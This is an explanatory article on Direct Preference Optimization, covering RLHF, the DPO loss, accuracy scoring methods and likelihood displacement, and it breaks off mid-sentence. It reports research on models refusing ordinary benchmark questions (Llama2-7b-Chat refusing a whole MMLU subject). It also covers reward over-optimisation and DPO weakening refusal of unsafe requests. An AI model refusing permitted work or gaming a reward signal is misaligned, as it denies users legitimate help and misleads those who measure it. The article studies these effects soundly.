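# Direct Preference Optimization and Accuracy on Downstream Tasks

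## Preference tuning and the measurement of task accuracy

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for adjusting a language model after its main training. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. It is one of several preference-tuning methods, which developers use mainly to make models more helpful and safer in conversation.

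People also use preference-tuned models for tasks that have a right answer, such as sorting customer messages by topic or answering exam questions. These are called downstream tasks, and the preference pairs may contain nothing like them. Some researchers have found that accuracy on downstream tasks falls after preference tuning, while others have found no change or a gain. To judge between these findings, a reader needs to know what preference tuning does to a model and how researchers calculate accuracy from its output, since the result depends on choices that are easy to miss.

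### Response probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁ to yₙ, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write this in logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

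log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A two-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Each further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so a long response usually has a very small probability even when every token is likely. To produce text, the model adds one token, takes the extended text as its new input and repeats. It can either add the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw a token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

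A model that has only been pre-trained, meaning trained to predict huge amounts of text, tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which received the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

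Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this. Developers collect prompts (x) with example answers (y) and adjust the model's parameters to maximise log P(y | x) over those examples. The loss covers only the answer tokens. In one of Xiao and Zhu's examples, the prompt asks for the sentiment of a restaurant review and the whole answer is "Positive", so SFT directly raises the probability of the correct label. Preference tuning is not directly tied to a label unless someone builds one into the preference pairs.

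### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

For many requests, the ideal answer is hard to write, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO and describes the usual RLHF pipeline, which starts from a model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

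That model generates pairs of responses to each prompt, and human labelers mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r(x, y). The labelers supplied only choices and no numbers, so fitting the network requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model:

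P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x. On the right, exp is the exponential function and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for y₁ gives about 0.73, and a three-point lead gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one.

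The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 points to both changes nothing, so the score has no fixed zero and no level that means "correct". Two wrong answers, one more polite than the other, are as valid a training example as a right answer paired with a wrong one.

In the last stage, developers optimise the language model against the reward model. The objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

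Here π_θ is the model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning, and θ is its parameters. E is the average over prompts x from a dataset and responses y that π_θ generates. The score r(x, y) comes from the reward model, whose parameters are now fixed. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model, normally the SFT model from which training began.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In this objective it equals the average of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the responses that π_θ generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the tuned model gives more probability to responses that were unlikely under the reference model. The number β (beta) controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. A response that is ten times as probable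 as it was under the reference model adds a penalty of β times ln 10, or about 2.3β. The extra reward needed to offset that penalty is about 0.23 points when β is 0.1 and 2.3 points when β is 1.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the tuned model could drift to responses unlike those on which the reward model is accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. The penalty limits change in general, so it protects accuracy on a downstream task only indirectly, by keeping the model close to a reference model that may or may not be good at that task.

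Xiao and Zhu count four models in the common version of RLHF: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward. DPO optimizes the same objective from the preference pairs alone, without training a separate reward model or generating new responses during training.

Lambert divides what developers now do after pre-training into SFT, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is right. He describes preference tuning as mostly about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. On that account, a developer who wants accuracy on a checkable task would try SFT or verifiable rewards first. The effect of preference tuning on accuracy still matters because most models go through it anyway.

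### Two ways to score a classifier

Classification means assigning a text one label from a fixed set. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a remark that the service at a restaurant was slower than expected, which a model should label "positive", "negative" or "neutral". The model responds with a full sentence stating that the polarity of the text can be classified as negative. This judgement is right, but a scoring program needs just the label.

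One solution is to give the model the prompt up to the point where the label belongs and choose the candidate label to which it assigns the highest probability. This requires no text generation and always yields a valid label. The alternative is to let the model write its response and then extract the label from the text, using either a simple search for the label words or a second model.

The two procedures can return different labels for the same model and input. Suppose that, after the restaurant prompt, the model assigns a next-token probability of 0.60 to "The", 0.20 to "Negative", 0.15 to "Positive" and 0.05 to "Neutral". Comparing the label probabilities gives "negative", but greedy decoding begins with "The" and may well continue to a positive verdict. The comparison uses only the 40% of cases in which the response opens with a bare label. If 70% of the responses that open with "The"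 end in a positive verdict, the total probability of "positive" is 0.15 + (0.60 × 0.70) = 0.57, so the label comparison has picked the less probable verdict.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often six chat models' first-token answers differed from their written answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The first-token answer was the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of the response. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two answers differed on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 41.0% by text and 34.9% by first token. For an early Mistral 7B model, they differed on 15.1%, and the accuracies were almost equal, at 52.0% and 51.2%. Part of the mismatch came from conversational openings such as "Sure", and part came from refusals. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in the subject "moral scenarios", so it failed that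 subject by text, although the first-token method still recorded answers.

The mismatch was worst in models with heavy tuning on conversational or safety data. This makes the effect of preference tuning harder to measure, because tuning can change how a response opens. A first-token score could fall after tuning even if the written answers are as good as before, and a text score could fall because the model refuses more often.

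The problem persists in newer models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited tests of cybersecurity knowledge on ten recent models. On one benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by label probability and 45.7% by generated text. Qwen3.6 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 59.2% by probability and 85.9% by text. These are extreme cases. Eight of the ten models showed some gap, and the median among them was only 2.8 percentage points. But many of the accuracy changes that people attribute to a training method are also only a few points, so a before-and-after comparison means little unless both scores come from the same procedure.

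When accuracy is measured from generated text, it also depends on the rule for reading the label. Berriche and colleagues scored one set of outputs from the model Primus-Merged at 0.3% when the whole output had to match the answer exactly, and at 80.0% when only the beginning of the output had to match.

Label probabilities are hard to compare when the labels differ in length. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) compares scoring rules for biomedical text, using five label names of three to five tokens. A researcher can sum the log-probabilities of a label's tokens or average them. If a three-token label has a log-probability of −0.5 per token and a five-token label has −0.4 per token, the sums are −1.5 and −2.0, so summing favours the short label and averaging favours the long one. Averaging is a common rule of thumb, but summing is better justified in theory because it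 reflects the model's actual probabilities for the label strings.

*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) describes two more variants. One corrects for how probable an option is without the question and its context. The other scores a short marker, such as A or B, instead of the option's full text. Using markers introduces another source of instability. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 open models rate symptoms from clinical interviews on a four-letter scale. Reversing the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people the models flagged for depression by a median of 21 percentage points.

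### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1

The simplest measure of classification performance is accuracy, the share of predicted labels that are correct. It can mislead when one class is much larger than the others. For this reason, *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a study of software requirements, reports macro-F1, as does much other work on classification.

Suppose a model sorts 100 customer messages, of which 10 are urgent and 90 are routine. It labels 6 messages urgent, 4 of them correctly, and the other 94 routine, 88 of them correctly. Its accuracy is (4 + 88)/100, or 92%.

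For a given class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model identifies. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low whenever either is low.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Routine | 88/94 = 0.94 | 88/90 = 0.98 | 0.96 |

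Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, here about 0.73. Each class counts equally, regardless of size. A model that labelled every message routine would reach 90% accuracy, only two points lower, but its F1 for the urgent class would be zero and its macro-F1 about 0.47.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives an equivalent form of F1 that is easier to compute: twice the number of correct predictions of a class, divided by the number of times the model predicted the class plus the number of its true members. For the urgent messages, this is 8/(6 + 10) = 0.50. Macro-F1 can therefore change when a model starts to overuse or avoid a label, even if accuracy stays the same.

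Evaluations also need a rule for written responses from which no label can be extracted. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) counts them as errors in its main score. It also calculates macro-F1 on the readable answers alone, but warns that unreadable ones may be more common in some classes than in others. Leaving them out can greatly inflate accuracy. In one task of the cybersecurity audit, Gemma-4 gave only 2 readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, so it scored 100% on the readable answers and 0.2% on all 1,000.

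### The alignment tax

What people prefer can differ from what a task score measures. Türkoğlu (2026) gives two examples in *Large Language Models*. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models with RLHF and found that labelers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Zheng and colleagues found that training a model on selected conversations raised its score on a conversation test judged by GPT-4 but hardly changed its MMLU score.

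In those examples, the preference score rose without a matching rise in knowledge. Training on human preferences can also have a worse effect, a loss of general capability that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reported an early case in the same InstructGPT work. Experiments are needed to show whether tuning a model on preference pairs with DPO lowers, maintains or raises its accuracy and macro-F1 on a downstream task, and what determines the result.

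## How DPO trains on preference pairs without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues showed that RLHF's separate reward model is unnecessary. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Preference pairs can then train the language model directly.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The starting point is the objective from the previous section, which maximises E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). With the KL term written out as a difference of log-probabilities, both terms are averages over the responses that the model generates, so for a single prompt x they combine. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

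minimise E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β]

The last two terms are the logarithm of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), with a minus sign in front. The expression therefore resembles a KL divergence between π and that product. The product is not a probability distribution, however, because its values over all possible responses do not add up to 1. Dividing it by their total, Z(x), makes it one:

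Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on π, so it adds only a constant to the objective. What remains is a true KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 2 and 0. With β at 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. With β at 0.5, they are 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01.

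For a real language model, nobody can compute Z(x), since the sum runs over every possible text. The way round this is to take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(β log[π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

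This formula gives the probability of a labeler's choice without any reference to a reward network. The remaining step is to put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π* and to adjust its parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss:

L = −E[log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])]

Here E is the average over the preference pairs in the dataset. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert works through every line of the algebra and then computes the loss in four lines of code.

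The implicit reward of a response is β log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so the loss on a pair is −log σ(margin).

### What an update does to a pair

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, the vector that describes how the loss changes with each parameter:

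∇L = −β · E[σ(−margin) · (∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x))]

The bracketed term on the right raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected response's probability. The factor σ(−margin) gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 0.95 at a margin of −3, where the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order, and 0.05 at a margin of 3, so a pair that the model already ranks well has little further influence.

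In the following example, β is 0.1, and the reference model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the chosen response and 0.05 to the rejected one. The changes in the example are much larger than a real update would produce.

| Stage | Probability of chosen | Probability of rejected | Implicit reward of chosen | Implicit reward of rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
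| After an update | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.041 | −0.022 | 0.063 | 0.662 | 0.48 |
| Much later | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.161 | −0.322 | 0.483 | 0.481 | 0.38 |

Before training, the model and the reference model are the same, so both implicit rewards are zero. After the update, the chosen response has an implicit reward of 0.1 × ln(0.03/0.02), or 0.041, and the rejected one has 0.1 × ln(0.04/0.05), or −0.022. The margin is now positive, so the loss has fallen. The model now ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward, but it is still more likely to write the rejected response, with probability 0.04, than the chosen one, with probability 0.03.

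The weight also depends on change from the reference model. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the SFT model already strongly favoured the chosen response. DPO therefore keeps widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses even on pairs that the SFT model gets right. Because the loss depends only on the relative gap, it can fall even while the chosen response loses probability (the next section covers this).

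Rafailov and colleagues found that this kind of weighting is important. They also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, but uses neither the weight nor a reference model. On a summarisation task, the model trained this way produced long strings of the word "when". They attributed this to lowering the probability of rejected responses without constraint.

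### What beta controls

In the derivation, β determines how far the probabilities must move to account for a given preference. If labelers choose one response over another 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by 3 to the power 1/β. This factor is 3 when β is 1, 9 when β is 0.5 and about 59,000 when β is 0.1. If the dataset contains only one judgement of the pair, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no finite optimum.

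This is why the usual advice is that a large β keeps the model near the reference and a small β lets it move away. The relationship is less simple in practice because β also multiplies the gradient. At the start of training, the weight is 0.5, so the gradient with respect to each pair's log-probability gap has magnitude β/2, and a small β means small steps.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the effect by training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at four values of β with the same learning rate. The KL divergence from the reference model peaked at 0.83 per token, at an intermediate β of 0.002. It was 0.54 at a β of 0.01, and the model barely changed at the smallest value, 0.0005. The effect is easy to see because Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent. The adaptive optimizers that most developers use hide part of it, though it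 reappears when β is very small.

The loss is also a poor measure of how much DPO has changed a model. It depends only on the product of β and the log-probability gap, and Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold. Readers therefore can't tell from β and the final loss alone how much a model changed, which matters for any claim about the change's effect on accuracy.

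### The reward model inside the policy

The subtitle of the 2023 paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Anyone who has the tuned model and the reference model can compute the implicit reward of any response and use it to rank candidates, as they would with a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that if β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written as an implicit reward plus a constant that may differ between prompts. These constants affect neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy.

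*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that DPO keeps only two of RLHF's four models in memory, the policy and the reference. DPO generates no new responses during training, so it relies on a fixed set, often written by another model. For this reason, Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that generated the pairs as the reference. If that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses, so that the reference has at least been trained on text of that kind.

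A model whose implicit rewards rank answers accurately can still be bad at producing good answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using preference pairs about graphs. The chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point in the graph once and returns to the start, and the rejected response was a route that failed to do so. After a one-billion-parameter model was trained on such pairs with the DPO loss, its implicit rewards ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. But the DPO-trained model never produced a correct cycle when asked to write one.

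The implicit reward depends on the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before. If training triples the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to three in a billion, the answer gains a positive implicit reward, but the model will still almost never write it. Preference accuracy by implicit reward therefore measures something different from task accuracy, even when every pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer.

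### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. The preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reference model must give every response nonzero probability, and both methods must use the same reference model and β. The data must also be sufficient to determine the preferences, and training must reach the minimum of the loss.

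Another condition concerns what the networks can represent. The algebra treats the policy as free to assign any probability to any response, whereas a real model has a limited number of parameters, and changing the probability of one response changes others. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out the consequences, assuming unlimited data. They judged each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty:

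| What the networks can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the optimal policy | DPO and RLHF are equally good |
| The true reward only | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| The optimal policy only | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Neither | Either can be better |

With limited data, RLHF needed far fewer samples than DPO on a task constructed so that the true reward depends on only a few of many features, because a reward model can exploit that simplicity and DPO cannot.

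Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give a small example of how DPO can fail when the policy is limited. Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Training starts from θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Nearly all the preference pairs compare A with C. Since labelers tend to prefer A, DPO raises θ to make A more likely, which necessarily makes B, the best response, less likely.

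With β at 2 and only the A–C pairs counting, the DPO optimum is θ = 0.5. The probabilities become 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the average reward falls to 1.88. DPO can therefore make the model worse by the labelers' own standard, even with unlimited data and labels that all reflect their true preferences. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have moved θ the other way. The example shows that this failure is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often it happens in language models, which are far more flexible than this one-parameter policy. It also shows why the mix of comparisons in a dataset can matter as much as the accuracy of the labels.

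Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that equivalence between the two methods also requires the RLHF optimum to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose it favours that response by 100 to 1, the chosen response's true reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the chosen response's relative probability by exp(2), about 7.4, which leaves the rejected response ahead by 13.5 to 1.

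The problem is real, but it does not break the equivalence in the sense used here. The substitution into the Bradley-Terry model uses only the change from the reference, so it holds whichever response ends up more probable, and the proof by Shi and colleagues does not require the preferred response to be the more probable one. In the example, RLHF would reach the same ratio of 13.5 to 1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also end up favouring the rejected response, and regard that as the correct trade-off under its objective. Their analysis does show that reaching the shared optimum does not guarantee that the model will prefer the better answer.

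### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three text-generation tasks, with models of up to six billion parameters. They mainly compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers commonly used for RLHF.

In the sentiment task, the model had to continue a film review in a positive tone from its first two to eight tokens. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and formed all six pairs from each set of four. An existing sentiment classifier decided which continuation in a pair was more positive. Because that classifier defined the true reward, they could measure the reward each method obtained for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of divergence.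 It even beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores.

The sentiment classifier in this task scores the tone of the text that the tuned model writes. The task does not require the model to label reviews as positive or negative itself, so the result does not show whether its ability to do so rose or fell.

For summarisation, the researchers used Reddit posts and existing human preferences between summaries. They started from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that others had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. GPT-4 then compared each method's output with a human-written summary. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both with greedy decoding, which was PPO's best setting. DPO's win rate also fell less than PPO's when the researchers sampled more randomly.

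Human judges, whose verdicts were used to check GPT-4's, preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's preferred method changed with the prompt. It favoured DPO 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time when the prompt just asked which summary covered the important points better. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges about as often as they agreed with one another, in roughly two thirds of cases.

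The dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations between people and an AI assistant, which the AI company Anthropic had collected. Each conversation ended in a preferred and a rejected reply. No suitable SFT model existed, so the team fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred replies and then applied DPO. GPT-4 compared the results with the preferred replies in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those replies. It did about as well as or better than generating 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which takes far more computation. The comparison with PPO is weak here because the team tested only one PPO model, a public one that they could not get to outperform the untuned Pythia model.

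These results support the claim that DPO can match or beat RLHF at producing text that people or GPT-4 prefer. The experiments measured reward and win rate, but did not test the models on unrelated tasks with right answers, either before or after tuning. One published dialogue sample shows that a preferred reply can contain a serious factual error. When asked for help with an essay on the US civil rights movement, the DPO model wrote that African Americans were the country's dominant racial and ethnic group at that time. GPT-4 still judged this reply more helpful than the dataset's preferred one, on the grounds that it was more detailed.

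### Open questions on generalisation and over-optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues asked how well DPO works on inputs unlike its training data, compared with learning from an explicit reward model. Their only test used models trained on Reddit posts to summarize news articles. DPO kept its lead over PPO, winning 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries to PPO's 26%, though both rates were well below those on Reddit.

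According to the survey by Xiao and colleagues, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that implicit and explicit reward models fit their training data about equally well, but that the implicit ones were on average 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response in five test settings with distribution shifts.

Razin and colleagues found that how implicit reward models compare with explicit ones depends on the kind of distribution shift. They trained both types on the same general preference data, starting from six language models of one to eight billion parameters. The implicit models did worse when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, but as well or better on mathematics and code. Their explanation is that an implicit reward depends on the exact tokens of a response, so raising it for one wording may not raise it for another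 with the same meaning. All these figures are preference accuracies, which measure how well a model ranks responses it is given.

The other question was over-optimisation, in which further training improves the training measure but makes the output worse. In the 2023 dialogue results, win rate fell slightly late in training, and the team wondered whether over-optimisation was the cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) followed this up by training Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of β.

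As the models moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. With the loosest constraint, win rates peaked after only a quarter of the data, then declined as the KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, deteriorated soonest. Neither the DPO loss nor preference accuracy by implicit reward was closely related to the win rate, so a developer watching them would have had little warning of the decline.

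## Why a lower DPO loss need not mean higher task accuracy

DPO loss can fall without an increase in task accuracy, which measures how often the model's top answer is correct. This can happen for four reasons. First, the chosen response in a pair may not be the correct one. Second, the loss depends only on how the chosen response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's, so a third response can become more likely than both. Third, a low loss requires the model to favor the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does, but this may not be enough to rank the correct answer first. Fourth, the loss contains no term for prompts or responses that are absent from the data.

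### Preferred responses that are not correct

Whoever builds the dataset decides what "chosen" means. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes preferences with a checkable best answer from those without one. Tests can show whether a program passes or fails, but the more efficient of two programs may still be far slower than one that nobody has written. If every chosen program passes its tests and every rejected one fails, the preferred program is also the correct one, and only the other three problems remain.

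DPO loss and task accuracy can diverge even when the preference data is built for a single purpose. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) made preference pairs to teach two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. But for more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals and a general-purpose reward model chose the preferred one, so those pairs carried no information about whether to refuse.

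### A loss that ignores the third label

Suppose a classifier must choose among labels A, B and C, and A is correct. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the only preference pair, A is chosen and B is rejected, and β is 0.1.

| Model | A | B | C | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.693 | A |
| Tuned, probability moves to C | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.590 | 0.547 | C |
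| Tuned, probability moves to A | 0.904 | 0.023 | 0.074 | 0.547 | A |

In the second row, A's log-probability has changed by ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.223 and B's by ln(0.01/0.3) = −3.401. The margin is 0.1 × (−0.223 + 3.401) = 0.318, and the loss is −log σ(0.318) = 0.547. The loss has fallen even though the correct label has lost probability and the prediction has changed from right to wrong. C's probability does not enter the calculation, so every model that makes A 40 times as probable as B has the same loss, whether A's probability is 0.9 or 0.04.

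In a more extreme case from Yin and colleagues, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.3, the rejected one 0.2 and a third response 0.5. If training changes these to 0.2, 0 and 0.8, the loss falls to zero even though the chosen response has become less probable.

These examples show that a low loss is compatible with a wrong answer, but not that training leads to one. If the model could adjust the scores of A, B and C independently, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged, as in the third row of the table. The model can reach the second row only if the update to A and B also raises C's score, which can happen in a neural network because the labels share parameters.

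Adding a pair that prefers A to C helps, though not immediately. In the second row, the loss on that new pair is 0.761, so the average over both pairs is 0.654, still below the starting value of 0.693. The average loss can therefore fall while the model makes a new error, even when the pairs cover every wrong label. Further training would penalise the error, and a sufficiently flexible model would eventually rank A first. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single optimum if every response has some chance of appearing in a pair and the reference model gives each one some probability. No dataset can meet that condition for all possible texts, although one can for three labels.

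### Likelihood displacement

The fall in A's probability is an example of likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable even as the DPO loss falls. Several groups had observed this before Razin and colleagues named it. Since a model's probabilities add up to 1, the probability that the chosen response loses must go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

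Earlier explanations were long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement and needed only a one-token answer. They gave each model one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, then ran DPO separately on each of ten prompts, with a single preference pair per run. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over the ten runs.

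| Model | Pair | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" in several spellings, "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", "Yes" after a space |

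The last row is harmless to a human reader, and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" would still give the right answer. But a program that requires the exact string "Yes" could record a failure.

The first two rows are more troubling, since training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. This happened because of how a model scores tokens. It stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary and computes the token's score as the dot product of that vector with the model's internal vector for the text so far. To widen the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens, training shifts the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. This shift also raises the score of any other token whose vector points that way.

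Suppose the vectors for "Never", "No" and "Yes" have the values −2, −1 and 1 on some dimension, and "No" and "Never" are identical on every other dimension. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is then 1 on that dimension and 0 elsewhere. A shift of 1.5 in that direction changes the scores of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −3, −1.5 and 1.5. If their probabilities were 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, they become 0.004, 0.30 and 0.70. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen, which lowers the DPO loss, but the model's most likely answer has changed from "No" to "Yes".

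Razin and colleagues prove the general result for a simplified model in which the internal vectors are themselves adjustable parameters and training takes very small steps. The more similar the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors are, the stronger the downward pull on the chosen token. For longer responses, the similarity of the internal vectors matters as well. They measure it with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

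CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions in the chosen response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected response. The proof doesn't cover real networks, so the researchers tested the CHES score on two public preference datasets by training on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, the probability of the chosen responses always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in groups with low scores. Earlier work had proposed using the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, but that number did not predict displacement.

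Displacement also made the models refuse less often, even though the only goal of training was to make them refuse. On the training requests in the refusal data, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on test requests. When the researchers instead trained on human-labelled pairs with responses from a varied set of models, the chosen responses became more probable and refusal rates did not fall.

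A refusal rate does not measure accuracy on a task with right answers, and Razin and colleagues are cautious about extending the finding. They suggest that displacement may often be benign on general benchmarks, because DPO has often improved scores on them.

Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 work on over-optimisation, go further and argue that some decline is to be expected. Suppose SFT has made the reference model match the distribution of the chosen responses. Then, averaged over those responses,

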